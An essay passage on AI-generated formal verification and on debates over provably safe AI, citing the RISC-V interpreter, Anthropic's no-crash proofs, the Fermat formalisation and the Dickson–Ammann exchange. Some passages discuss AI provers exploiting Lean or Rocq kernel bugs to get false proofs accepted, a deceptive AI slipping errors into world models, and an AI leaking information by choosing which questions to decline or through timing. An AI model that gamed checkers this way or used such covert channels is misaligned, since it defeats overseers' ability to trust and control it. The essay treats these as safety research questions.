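If the robot starts with a safe plan, it will always have one, because the guard either approves a new safe plan or keeps the old one. This is an inductive invariant, so it holds indefinitely and for any network. The proof concerns only the guard, the braking system and the model of the robot's movement, so developers can replace the network with a far more capable one without repeating the proof.

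The guarantee depends on that model being right. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 3.125 metres to stop from 2.5 metres per second and hits the wall. The calculation also assumes that nobody steps into the robot's path. Engineers can include wet floors and moving people in the model, but the robot then has to drive more slowly, and there may be other dangers they haven't thought of.

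Language-model agents often have no equivalent of braking. An agent can't take back an email after someone has read it, or a password after publishing it. Designers can sometimes make actions reversible, such as by delaying payments for a day or letting the agent work on a copy of the files. For other actions, the guard has to recognise the harm in advance. It can compare a recipient with a list or an amount with a limit, but if it only checks who receives a message, it would let through dangerous medical advice.

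## Experiments with proofs written by AI

A guard is ordinary software, so people can verify it the way they verified seL4. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, including the work on reusable libraries. Since 2025, language models have written proofs many times longer than seL4's, in some cases within days. The models still make mistakes often, and their proofs are reliable only because a separate program checks every step.

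### Why an unreliable prover can be enough

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq have a kernel, a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. A language model writes a proof of a given statement. If the kernel rejects it, the proof assistant reports where the proof failed and what remained to be proved, and the model uses this information in its next attempt.

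In the warehouse, for example, a model might first try the collision requirement itself as the inductive invariant. The proof assistant would show that the proof fails where a robot enters a cell it has reserved, and the model could then add reservations to the invariant.

The model can be wrong most of the time because the kernel rejects faulty proofs. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 500 independent attempts have a more than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof. But the checker must be almost perfect. A human referee who missed one faulty proof in a hundred would be over 99 per cent likely to accept at least one faulty proof from the same 500 attempts.

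The programmer Adam Langley writes in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters, so nobody has to understand it. He adds that a proof's structure still affects maintenance, because engineers have to repair proofs when the code changes, and that a very complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory. Cheap AI provers reduce the maintenance burden because they can write a new proof after each change.

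### A processor interpreter in 30 minutes

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had an agent build and verify a small, complete program. The program is an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. It reads machine instructions and updates a simulated processor's registers and memory. The researchers supplied requirements based on the RISC-V manual, and nobody intervened after that.

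The agent used the language model Claude Opus 4.7. It first wrote a plan that separated pure calculation from tasks such as input and output, because Rocq can't express those tasks directly. It then wrote the calculations as Rocq functions and stated and proved theorems about them. For example, it proved that a jump instruction always jumps to an even address and leaves memory unchanged. If several repairs of a proof failed, the agent was supposed to compare the theorem and the program with the requirement again, and to ask a person for help if a new proof also failed.

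The run took less than 30 minutes and used about 21 million tokens. It produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, which a tool translated into 2,848 lines of C++. Another 88 lines of unverified C++ handled input and output. The finished program passed 265 tests, and 12 hours of random testing with 98 million inputs found no crashes.

This is good evidence that a model can produce a program and a matching proof. It is weaker evidence that the program implements RISC-V correctly, because the model also wrote the theorems. One theorem about the jump instruction uses the same formula for the new address as the program does, so both could contain the same misreading of the manual. The model also wrote the 265 tests, and the random tests checked only for crashes and hangs. Comparing the program with an interpreter written by other people would have been a better check.

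Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, which relies on an automatic solver. The agent wrote 2,070 lines but didn't finish the verification in 30 minutes. The solver kept running out of time without reporting what was missing, so the agent tried one formulation after another. Langley describes a similar problem in the language F*, whose solver can run for hours without indicating whether it will finish. Rocq's error messages were more useful to the agent, though one run with each tool can't show how large the difference usually is.

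### The Anthropic and Theorem project

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 existing open-source libraries.

The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for failures. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to the functions under test. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible* covers 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and the work took a few weeks.

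The researchers turned each fuzz test into a theorem. A fuzz test checks that the program doesn't fail on the inputs the fuzzer tries. The theorem states that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without crashing, making a memory error or violating an assertion, a condition that programmers have written into the code. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

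This choice avoided most of the work of specifying what each library should do, because a crash is a fault in almost any program and the fuzz tests already existed. But the guarantee is limited, since a library that reads a file and returns the wrong contents still satisfies the theorem as long as it exits normally and no assertion fails.

Claude proved these theorems about machine code for RISC-V processors, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. Because the proofs are about machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler, and the method doesn't depend on the programming language. The formal model covers a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory and all its library code built in, as well as the Linux behaviour it relies on. The model leaves out faults from multithreading, code loaded while the program runs, and misbehaving hardware, according to OpenNET's news report *Аnthropic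 развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

Many proofs failed at first because the theorem was false. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In these cases the proof applies only to the repaired program, so users have no guarantee until they install it.

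Anthropic also published program specifications that Claude could not prove. The 239 entry points are the successes, so a failure rate would also have to count these attempts. Libraries in OSS-Fuzz have also undergone years of testing, so they probably had fewer errors to repair than ordinary software.

Two smaller parts of the project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. It also wrote, in Rust, an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. To test whether that description is right, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results matched in 99.95 per cent of cases, leaving about 850 differences. OpenNET says these were known edge cases.

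### What 180 million lines of proof measure

The proofs for the libraries total about 180 million lines of Rocq, roughly 900 times as many as the seL4 proof. cJSON, a C library that reads JSON data, reportedly has 391 lines of C and about 630,000 lines of proof. That is 1,611 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4.

The two ratios measure different things. The seL4 figure compares a proof about C code with that code. The cJSON proof covers every machine instruction in a compiled program, including the parts of the C library that the program uses. OpenNET gives typical figures of 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. If the cJSON program is about that size, it has 46 instructions for each of the 391 lines. A line of C usually compiles to far fewer, so most of the instructions would have to come from other code.

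The seL4 team also had more reason than Claude to keep its proof short. The team had to write, read and maintain the proof by hand, so it looked for general lemmas that would save work. Claude could repeat similar arguments for thousands of instructions.

Fang and Xiong's interpreter has 922 lines of specifications and proofs for 821 lines of functions, a ratio of 1.1. Its theorems mostly describe single instructions, and some nearly repeat the program. The cJSON proof has a ratio more than a thousand times higher, yet its theorem only rules out crashes. These figures support Heiser's view that the ratio is meaningless as a measure of how much a team has proved.

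### Fermat's Last Theorem

The 180 million lines are split among many separate proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem tests whether AI agents can complete a single proof with thousands of connected parts. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to formalise the proof, which means rewriting it so that Lean can check every step. He and his collaborators expected the work to take years.

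In August 2026, a group of Claude agents completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines of Lean, of which 2.5 million are generated boilerplate. People sometimes suggested priorities, but they wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement to prove.

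Earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some progress at first but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform developed by Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which others, so an agent can pick an open statement without knowing the whole project. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, which makes checking faster, and describes each theorem in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it. About 7 per cent of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

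A change in how the work was organised made the difference, and organisation also limits large software proofs. The agents usually checked each other's statements before trying to prove them, and this caught several false ones early. A false intermediate statement wastes time but can't make the final theorem wrong, because the kernel will not accept a proof of it. The agents were poor at predicting how long a step would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an important theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

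The agents had the large advantage of a published proof to follow. They used a simplified version of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, and had to fill in what it leaves out. Someone verifying an existing program rarely has a comparable text that explains why the program works. But arguments about software tend to be much shallower, and the no-crash proofs show that a model can find many of them without such a guide.

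Later work has removed the advantage for at least one theorem. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean.

### Benchmarks and an expensive failure

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks, whereas people running large projects can report their successes selectively. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. On an older set of Dafny tasks that asked only for the proof, the best score had risen from 68 to 96 per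 cent in about a year.

Dafny did best here but failed in the interpreter experiment. These results are compatible because a solver can settle a short task almost without help, while in a long project the agent often has to find out why a proof failed. The tasks in the three languages also came from partly different sources, so the percentages don't measure the languages alone.

These scores are more than a year old, and current models are much better at writing proofs, but they do much worse when they also have to decide what to prove. In a 2026 test, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code translated programs into Lean and stated theorems about them. Lean's type checker accepted every file they wrote, but the researchers estimated that the agents' theorems covered at most 16 per cent of the content of the reference theorems.

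More attempts don't always lead to a proof. One developer ran Claude for four days on a Rocq proof about a programming language, which cost about $3,000. Claude compiled its work more than 3,000 times. It chose a sound overall approach and wrote about 1,000 lines of supporting definitions and lemmas, but it never connected an old definition to the new one that replaced it. Five lemmas were still marked "Admitted", which makes Rocq accept them without proof. The repeated checks prevented a false claim of success, but the developer couldn't tell from them whether another day would have been enough.

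### Neural networks as certificates

A proof can be a neural network instead of text. *Neural Model Checking* (2024), by Mirco Giacobbe, Daniel Kroening and colleagues, trains one to serve as the certificate for a circuit.

Suppose a timer counts from 0 to 9, rings, and starts again at 0. It must always ring again. The number 9 − count falls at every step without a ring and can't go below zero, so the timer must eventually ring. A quantity like this is called a ranking function, and it can be used to prove a liveness property, just as an invariant can be used to prove a safety property.

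For a real circuit, the right quantity may be a complicated combination of many registers. Giacobbe and colleagues generate random runs of the circuit and train a small network whose output falls whenever it should. As with the learned Lyapunov functions for drones, a solver then checks the network, and training can continue on any step where the network fails. If the solver finds no such step, the requirement holds in every case, even though the training used only samples.

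The researchers report that this method outperformed leading academic and commercial model checkers on a set of standard hardware designs. The solver has to analyze the network as well as the circuit, so a certificate that needs a very large network may be too hard to check.

### What to check before believing a proof

A kernel checks only that a proof proves its statement. People can't rule out other problems by reading millions of lines written by a model, so they use a few specific checks.

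The first checks look at what the proof assumes. Lean lets users put the placeholder "sorry" where a proof is missing, and they can also add their own axioms. Someone who adds "no two robots ever collide" as an axiom can prove the warehouse safe in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. The Fermat proof contains no placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The proved theorem must also be the one people wanted. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by an AI model, many of them with Lean files. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 files (13 per cent) did not state the theorem their paper claimed, although Lean had accepted them. For the Fermat proof, a separate program called a comparator confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The comparison works because mathematicians wrote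 Mathlib's version independently and it is short enough to read.

Most software has no independent statement to compare its theorems with, and those theorems depend on long definitions. A theorem that the warehouse has no collisions would be true but useless if the model's rules accidentally prevented every robot from moving. It would also be useless if a collision were defined only as two robots entering a cell in the same step. A person has to read these definitions or test them, for example by asking for a proof that a robot can reach the other end of the floor.

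The kernel itself may contain an error. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, then called Coq. Such a bug could let someone prove a false statement. These bugs have rarely misled human users, because a proof that exploits one usually looks odd to the person writing it. AI provers increase the risk, because a model that makes thousands of attempts and learns only whether the kernel accepts them may come across a bug and exploit it.

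Independent checkers reduce this risk, since a false proof would have to pass all of them. Anthropic had two external checkers examine the Fermat proof, and six programs have checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But adding checkers doesn't help if the statement being proved is wrong, because they all check the same statement.

Readers can also misunderstand how much a correct proof covers. The Ethereum Foundation examined a published verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces short cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The verification established strong security properties for some parts of the system, but it had known limitations and recently discovered gaps. The foundation recommends that developers describe such results more clearly.

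### Which costs have fallen

The cost of finding a proof has fallen sharply. The Fermat run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each of its 29,511 theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that these tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. Buzzard's project has a five-year grant of £1 million. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which was far shorter, took people about 20 work-years.

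People are also less involved than they were a short time ago. In July 2025, Category Labs needed four person-weeks to prove in Rocq that, in a model of its blockchain, every accepted transaction can pay its fees. In an early trial of Claude Code, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that the agent could complete many difficult steps alone but still needed a human "project manager". The agents in the Fermat run mostly managed themselves. These projects differ too much to show how quickly human involvement is declining, and the published costs leave out most of the work of building the tools.

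Writing specifications has not become cheaper to the same extent. The table shows where the largest experiments got theirs.

| Project | Proof and formal code | Time | Source of the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-V interpreter | 1,859 lines of Rocq | 30 minutes | The agent's reading of the manual |
| No-crash proofs | 180 million lines of Rocq | A few weeks | Existing fuzz tests |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines of Lean | 11 days | One line, identical to Mathlib's statement |

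The two large projects started with requirements that were already exact or easy to make exact. Cryptographic software offers a similar starting point, because researchers have already defined in Lean much of what it should compute. An Ethereum Foundation project uses these definitions to verify Rust code from two systems in use, Plonky3 and RISC Zero.

For other software, a model can help to write the specification, but someone has to decide whether it is right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how the head of Claude Code had a model formalise one of Anthropic's software packages. A few short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that a run like this doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. They think that now proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is specifications and models. They work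 for a company that sells verification services and has an interest in this conclusion, but the low coverage of AI-written theorems in the 2026 test supports it.

Models of existing systems also still take a lot of work to build. Python has no complete formal definition, and for unusual cases the only authority is CPython. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy its functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. After 613,318 lines of Lean, the accepted copies covered 16 per cent of CPython. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for crashes or memory corruption that ordinary Python code can cause. The tests are good evidence that the copies are faithful, but they can miss rare differences.

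Processors need models too, and some are harder to model than others. RISC-V is relatively simple, which helped with the no-crash proofs, but most servers and desktop computers use the more complicated x86 design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what Leip believes is the first published proof to cover the complete run of an ordinary x86 program under Linux. The project combined AI models with guidance from human experts. Even a careful processor model can be wrong. A team that verified xv6, a small operating system for teaching, found 11 bugs in xv6, one in the formal description of RISC-V it used, and one in the tool that translated that description into Lean.

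The team could recognise the error in the RISC-V description because a manual defines what each instruction does. None of these experiments verified a learned agent. Verifying one would require a world model that describes people, websites or a warehouse floor, and an AI prover can't use a proof to check whether that description is accurate.

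## Forecasts that AI proof will close the gap, and the case against

Since 2023, several researchers have predicted that AI will extend exhaustive verification far beyond its present reach. The modest forecasts concern ordinary software, where a proof needs only a specification and a model of a computer. The ambitious ones concern guarantees for AI systems that act in the physical world, or proofs that would keep even a superhuman AI under control. Those guarantees would also need a formal description of power grids, laboratories or people. Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough description in time, even with AI's help.

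### Cheap proofs of ordinary software

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) argued that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software development. For most programs, he reasoned, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. Language models were already writing proofs under expert guidance, and he thought the process could become fully automatic "in the next few years". Far more software would then be worth verifying, and a proof could replace human review of AI-written code. He expected the challenge to become writing specifications, but considered this much quicker than writing proofs.

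Ten months later, Lorica (2026) interviewed Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* The interview starts from the premise that generating code has become easy and verifying it is now a key challenge. De Moura says that two of the independent checkers for Lean proofs have now themselves been proved correct.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), the physicist Max Tegmark proposes that a powerful neural network should write a program together with a proof, and that people should then run the program instead of the network. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that people can extract this way. More capable AI would then be easier to control. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library for Python, disagrees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says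 that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so some learned systems will remain, along with their risks.

### Guarantees for systems that act in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get guarantees without verifying the network itself. The approach uses a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the AI's outputs against both.

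Suppose an AI system schedules power stations. The world model would describe how the grid responds to each schedule, and the specification might require the probability of a blackout to stay below some limit. The verifier would approve a schedule only if it could prove that the limit holds for every demand the model allows.

The paper describes a family of approaches and doesn't predict when they will work. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) defends these approaches as a research bet that deserves serious investment but isn't certain to succeed.

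### Provable control of very capable AI

The strongest and oldest forecast comes from *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which states that building very capable AI to provably meet human requirements "will soon be technically feasible" and that no other path guarantees control.

They reason that a superhuman adversary will find weaknesses that testing missed, but it can't prove a false statement or break the laws of physics. Tegmark (2023), in an earlier talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, therefore wanted harm to be physically impossible, however intelligent the AI is. Omohundro would require an AI to supply a proof of safety with each proposed action, and a gatekeeper would check the proof before allowing the action. Nobody would have to understand how the AI found the action or the proof.

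In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of human PhDs in about two years. They also thought that by then an AI tool might turn a specification into a verified program in an afternoon. In their most optimistic scenario, people would adapt Meta's language model Llama 4 to write verified software in 2025, and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear.

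Omohundro himself gives an example of why the physical part is difficult. In many memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Attackers can use this effect, known as Rowhammer, to get around protections that are correct in theory. A software proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't cover this attack. Omohundro wants formal models to include the relevant physics, but an intelligent adversary will look for any physics the models omit.

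Some of the people most worried about superhuman AI don't expect such proofs either. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligence will be good, because people might be wrong about how the world works.

### Proofs about models of the world

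Andrew Dickson (2024) makes the most detailed case against the two ambitious forecasts in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson first argues that a proof applies to a model, not to the world. For the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail, but the tool could not show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

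Hatfield-Dodds raises the related objection that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality well enough. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

Ammann accepts that no model is perfect but replies that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a sound over-approximation, which allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Models can also leave out detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot beat most of the people it played. Ammann notes that this simulation had no certified error bound.

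The logic is the same as for abstraction in software, except that the physical world has no source code from which to compute an abstraction. SLAM could compute an abstraction of a driver from the driver's code, so a theorem could show that the abstraction left nothing out. Engineers can measure a temperature many times and choose a generous limit, but the claim that the temperature will never exceed that limit remains a scientific judgement.

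Dickson also objects that advocates promise a failure rate of zero when only estimates are possible. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proof can establish an upper bound on a probability, such as a risk of at most 1 per cent that a component overheats. If long-term guarantees are unachievable, a verifier can approve a system for a short period and shut it down unless it passes again.

Verifying shorter periods makes each proof easier, but the risks add up. Suppose a verifier approves a controller one day at a time, with a bound of 1 per cent on the probability of an accident each day. If the actual risk equalled that bound and the days were independent, an accident within a year would be about 97 per cent likely. To guarantee a yearly risk below 1 per cent, the daily bound would have to be about 0.0027 per cent, so the world model would have to be accurate about much rarer events.

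Ammann's final safeguard is a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a cautious backup if they differ. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called this an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. That objection is too strong, because someone can believe a guarantee that depends on a model and still have reason to check the model. The monitor helps only if the mismatch appears before the harm does. A warehouse robot can detect a wet floor during a gentle stop, but an agent may get no such warning before it sends a damaging email.

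### Harms that are hard to model

Dickson argues that the most serious threats are also the hardest to model. His main example is a machine that synthesises DNA and comes with a proof that it can't produce anything harmful. He writes that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a proof that a DNA sequence is safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

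Ammann and Omohundro both answer by changing what the proof has to show. Ammann proposes checking only whether a virus can enter human cells. A computer would model whether each pair of a viral protein and a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for an over-approximation. It wouldn't cover another route Dickson mentions, inserting a sequence directly into human DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The check would also be unsound if the computer misjudged a single dangerous pair. Ammann accepts that the full plan is too hard for current technology.

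Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never meant to prove sequences safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is an ordinary guard, much closer to what people have already verified. But the proof doesn't cover the board's mistakes, and a researcher who needs a new sequence has to wait for approval. In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Hatfield-Dodds set a similar exercise, which was to write a world model and a specification that block unsafe outcomes in a biology lab without blocking legitimate research.

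Dickson's other example is a chatbot that provably never misinforms anyone. Its developer would have to predict who will read an answer and what they will do with it, and even a true statement can mislead out of context. Ammann largely concedes this point, saying that natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety and that the approach suits few problems that depend on what individuals do. Ammann argues that it fits well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, and that securing those would limit the damage that criminals or an uncontrolled AI could cause.

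Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about the need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when they argue that the work is important. He adds that different people often make the two arguments.

Some researchers are more optimistic about specifications. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) sees no principled reason why feelings, values or relationships couldn't be formalised in a rich enough language. But even with a language that can express human values, people would still have to work out which formula is right. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post recalled that cryptographers needed decades to define concepts that seem much simpler. Ammann would avoid the problem by specifying only which states a system must not enter, which is easier than describing everything people want.

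### Missing measurements

A precise prediction needs precise initial data. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes. He expects similar gaps for most serious threats.

Ammann replies that complete data would matter only for a model that predicts exactly what will happen. A model that allows for uncertainty can start from a range of possible conditions.

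This is correct, but it makes the proof harder. In the spacecraft docking task, for example, one tool succeeded only when the range of starting velocities was halved. A sound model can therefore still be built from poor measurements, but it may be too vague to prove anything.

### Proving and modelling

Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with theorem proving, but he expects the greatest difficulties to come earlier, in modelling and specification. Experts have already spent something like millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping. He defines artificial general intelligence as matching a human expert, and he doubts that adding more such experts would bring a breakthrough soon. He concludes that major AI support for verification against serious AI threats will come with superintelligence "if it comes at all", which would be too late.

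Ammann expects AI to help much sooner, by drafting parts of a world model, searching for contradictions and showing people surprising consequences of what they have written. People would still have to read and approve the model, because an unreliable or deceptive AI could otherwise introduce errors into it.

In mid-2025, the evidence favoured neither side. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reports results for Verina, a benchmark of programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4 per cent, sound and complete specifications for 51.0 per cent, and successful proofs for only 3.6 per cent.

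A proof written by a language model can also hide a modelling error. Jones's *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* describes language models that replace a question with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent, and sometimes they aren't.

### Matching a proof to a machine

Suppose someone has a correct proof about a DNA synthesiser. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that their machine matches the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on at all. Dickson expects that guaranteeing a match would require intensive, continuous physical inspections.

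Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, which can show that a certificate belongs to a particular system and that nobody has changed it since. Users would still need tamper-resistant hardware to be sure that the machine runs the authenticated program. In 2026, Ammann still listed this problem as an open challenge in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme.

Software already has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how tests of a verified implementation of the compression library zlib revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. Symbolic Software (2026) examined libcrux, a verified cryptography library, and found two errors in a mathematical specification and one in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete.

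*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that such boundaries are the conditions under which a proof means something, not weaknesses. That fairly describes a careful proof, but the libcrux errors were inside the boundary its developers had drawn.

### Human psychology

Ammann's replies work only if the approximations are tight as well as sound. A model in which people may do anything after reading a message is sound, but it implies that any message could lead to disaster, so the verifier could never approve one. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. Hatfield-Dodds called claims that useful sound approximations are feasible "risible". He described the whole agenda as "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair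 because the original paper was less than a year old and several funded projects were under way.

The most concrete answer is to limit how much an AI can communicate. Ammann would require a proof that a solution is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that solution or decline, so each exchange would carry at most one bit of information. Another commenter read this as assuming that no message below some number of bits can manipulate a person, which would also limit how many questions people may ask.

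Nobody knows how many questions are safe to ask. An AI could spell out about 21 letters by choosing which of 100 questions to answer and which to decline. It could also send information by varying how much time or energy it takes to answer. The rule also excludes most of what people use language models for, because a letter or a piece of advice has no single correct version.

Omohundro would accept a restriction of this kind. He argues that people can solve their problems with an AI that takes only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs, and that an AI that can't provide a proof should not act in a dangerous setting. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post thought that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would make such systems hopelessly uncompetitive. Hatfield-Dodds adds that the restriction is unstable, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by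 repeatedly asking it what a robot should do next and carrying out the answer.

### Bets, markets and surveys

Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber bet on part of the dispute in 2024. Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed, among other projects, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design and at least three matching locks. Goldhaber wins if experts have seriously tried and failed to pick such a lock by the end of 2027.

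At these odds, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is about 9 per cent. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10 per cent, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a verified design, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win.

*The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, 2026) describes a lock that the engineer Shane Wighton designed without proving that it could not be picked. Turning the key moves the mechanism behind a solid barrier. Omohundro had recommended a similar separation between the part that reads the key and the part that checks it. Within weeks, Hackaday's *Defeating The Works By Design's Unpickable Lock* (2026) reported that the lock had been defeated. One reader commented that operating any lock changes something inside it that an attacker could in principle measure. A proof of a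 lock's security would have to state which measurements the attacker can make.

Manifold's play-money prediction market on Kleppmann's forecast, *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?*, gave a probability of 17 per cent in May 2026, with only about ten traders. It is also a poor measure of the forecast, because it resolves to "yes" only if a language made mainly for proofs enters the top ten of the TIOBE popularity index. AI could make verification routine for programs in Rust or C without many people learning a proof language such as Lean.

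Expert surveys offer little help. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked 130 specialists about the field's past, present and future, but before language models could write substantial proofs. No later survey seems to have asked whether AI will make capable agents verifiable.

### The record by December 2026

The forecasts about proof search came true, and some were too cautious. Goldhaber and Omohundro reported expectations of PhD-level proving by about 2026, and in November of that year Anthropic released its computer-checked AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Goldhaber and Omohundro's "afternoon" forecast holds for small programs such as the RISC-V interpreter, which took an agent under 30 minutes. No comparable result has appeared for their own example, software that safely controls an industrial process. The scenario for 2025 didn't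 happen either, since in 2026 Claude still found hundreds of errors in libraries that people had tested for years.

Kleppmann was right that proof writing could become automatic, and for some large projects this happened in less than a year. But he was too confident in proof checkers when he wrote that it was "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past one. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on July 25, 2026, and the Lean proof checker accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers released a fix within an hour.

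A false proof that a warehouse controller is safe might not attract the attention that a disproof of a famous conjecture does. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug?* proposes a wager on whether AI systems that cheat by exploiting soundness bugs in Lean will get past a cursory review by experts. Its author expects they will. No outcome is known yet.

Dickson's forecast that major AI support would come only with superintelligence was wrong about verified software, one of the defences advocates want against AI-driven attacks. A defender of Dickson could reply that a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis is already superhuman in mathematics. But Dickson's argument was mainly about modelling, where AI's record is mixed. AI agents have modelled parts of Python in Lean and helped to model processors, but nobody has used AI to build a world model of human biology or psychology that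 could support a safety proof. Dickson also predicted, correctly so far, that provably safe DNA synthesisers and chatbots wouldn't arrive soon.

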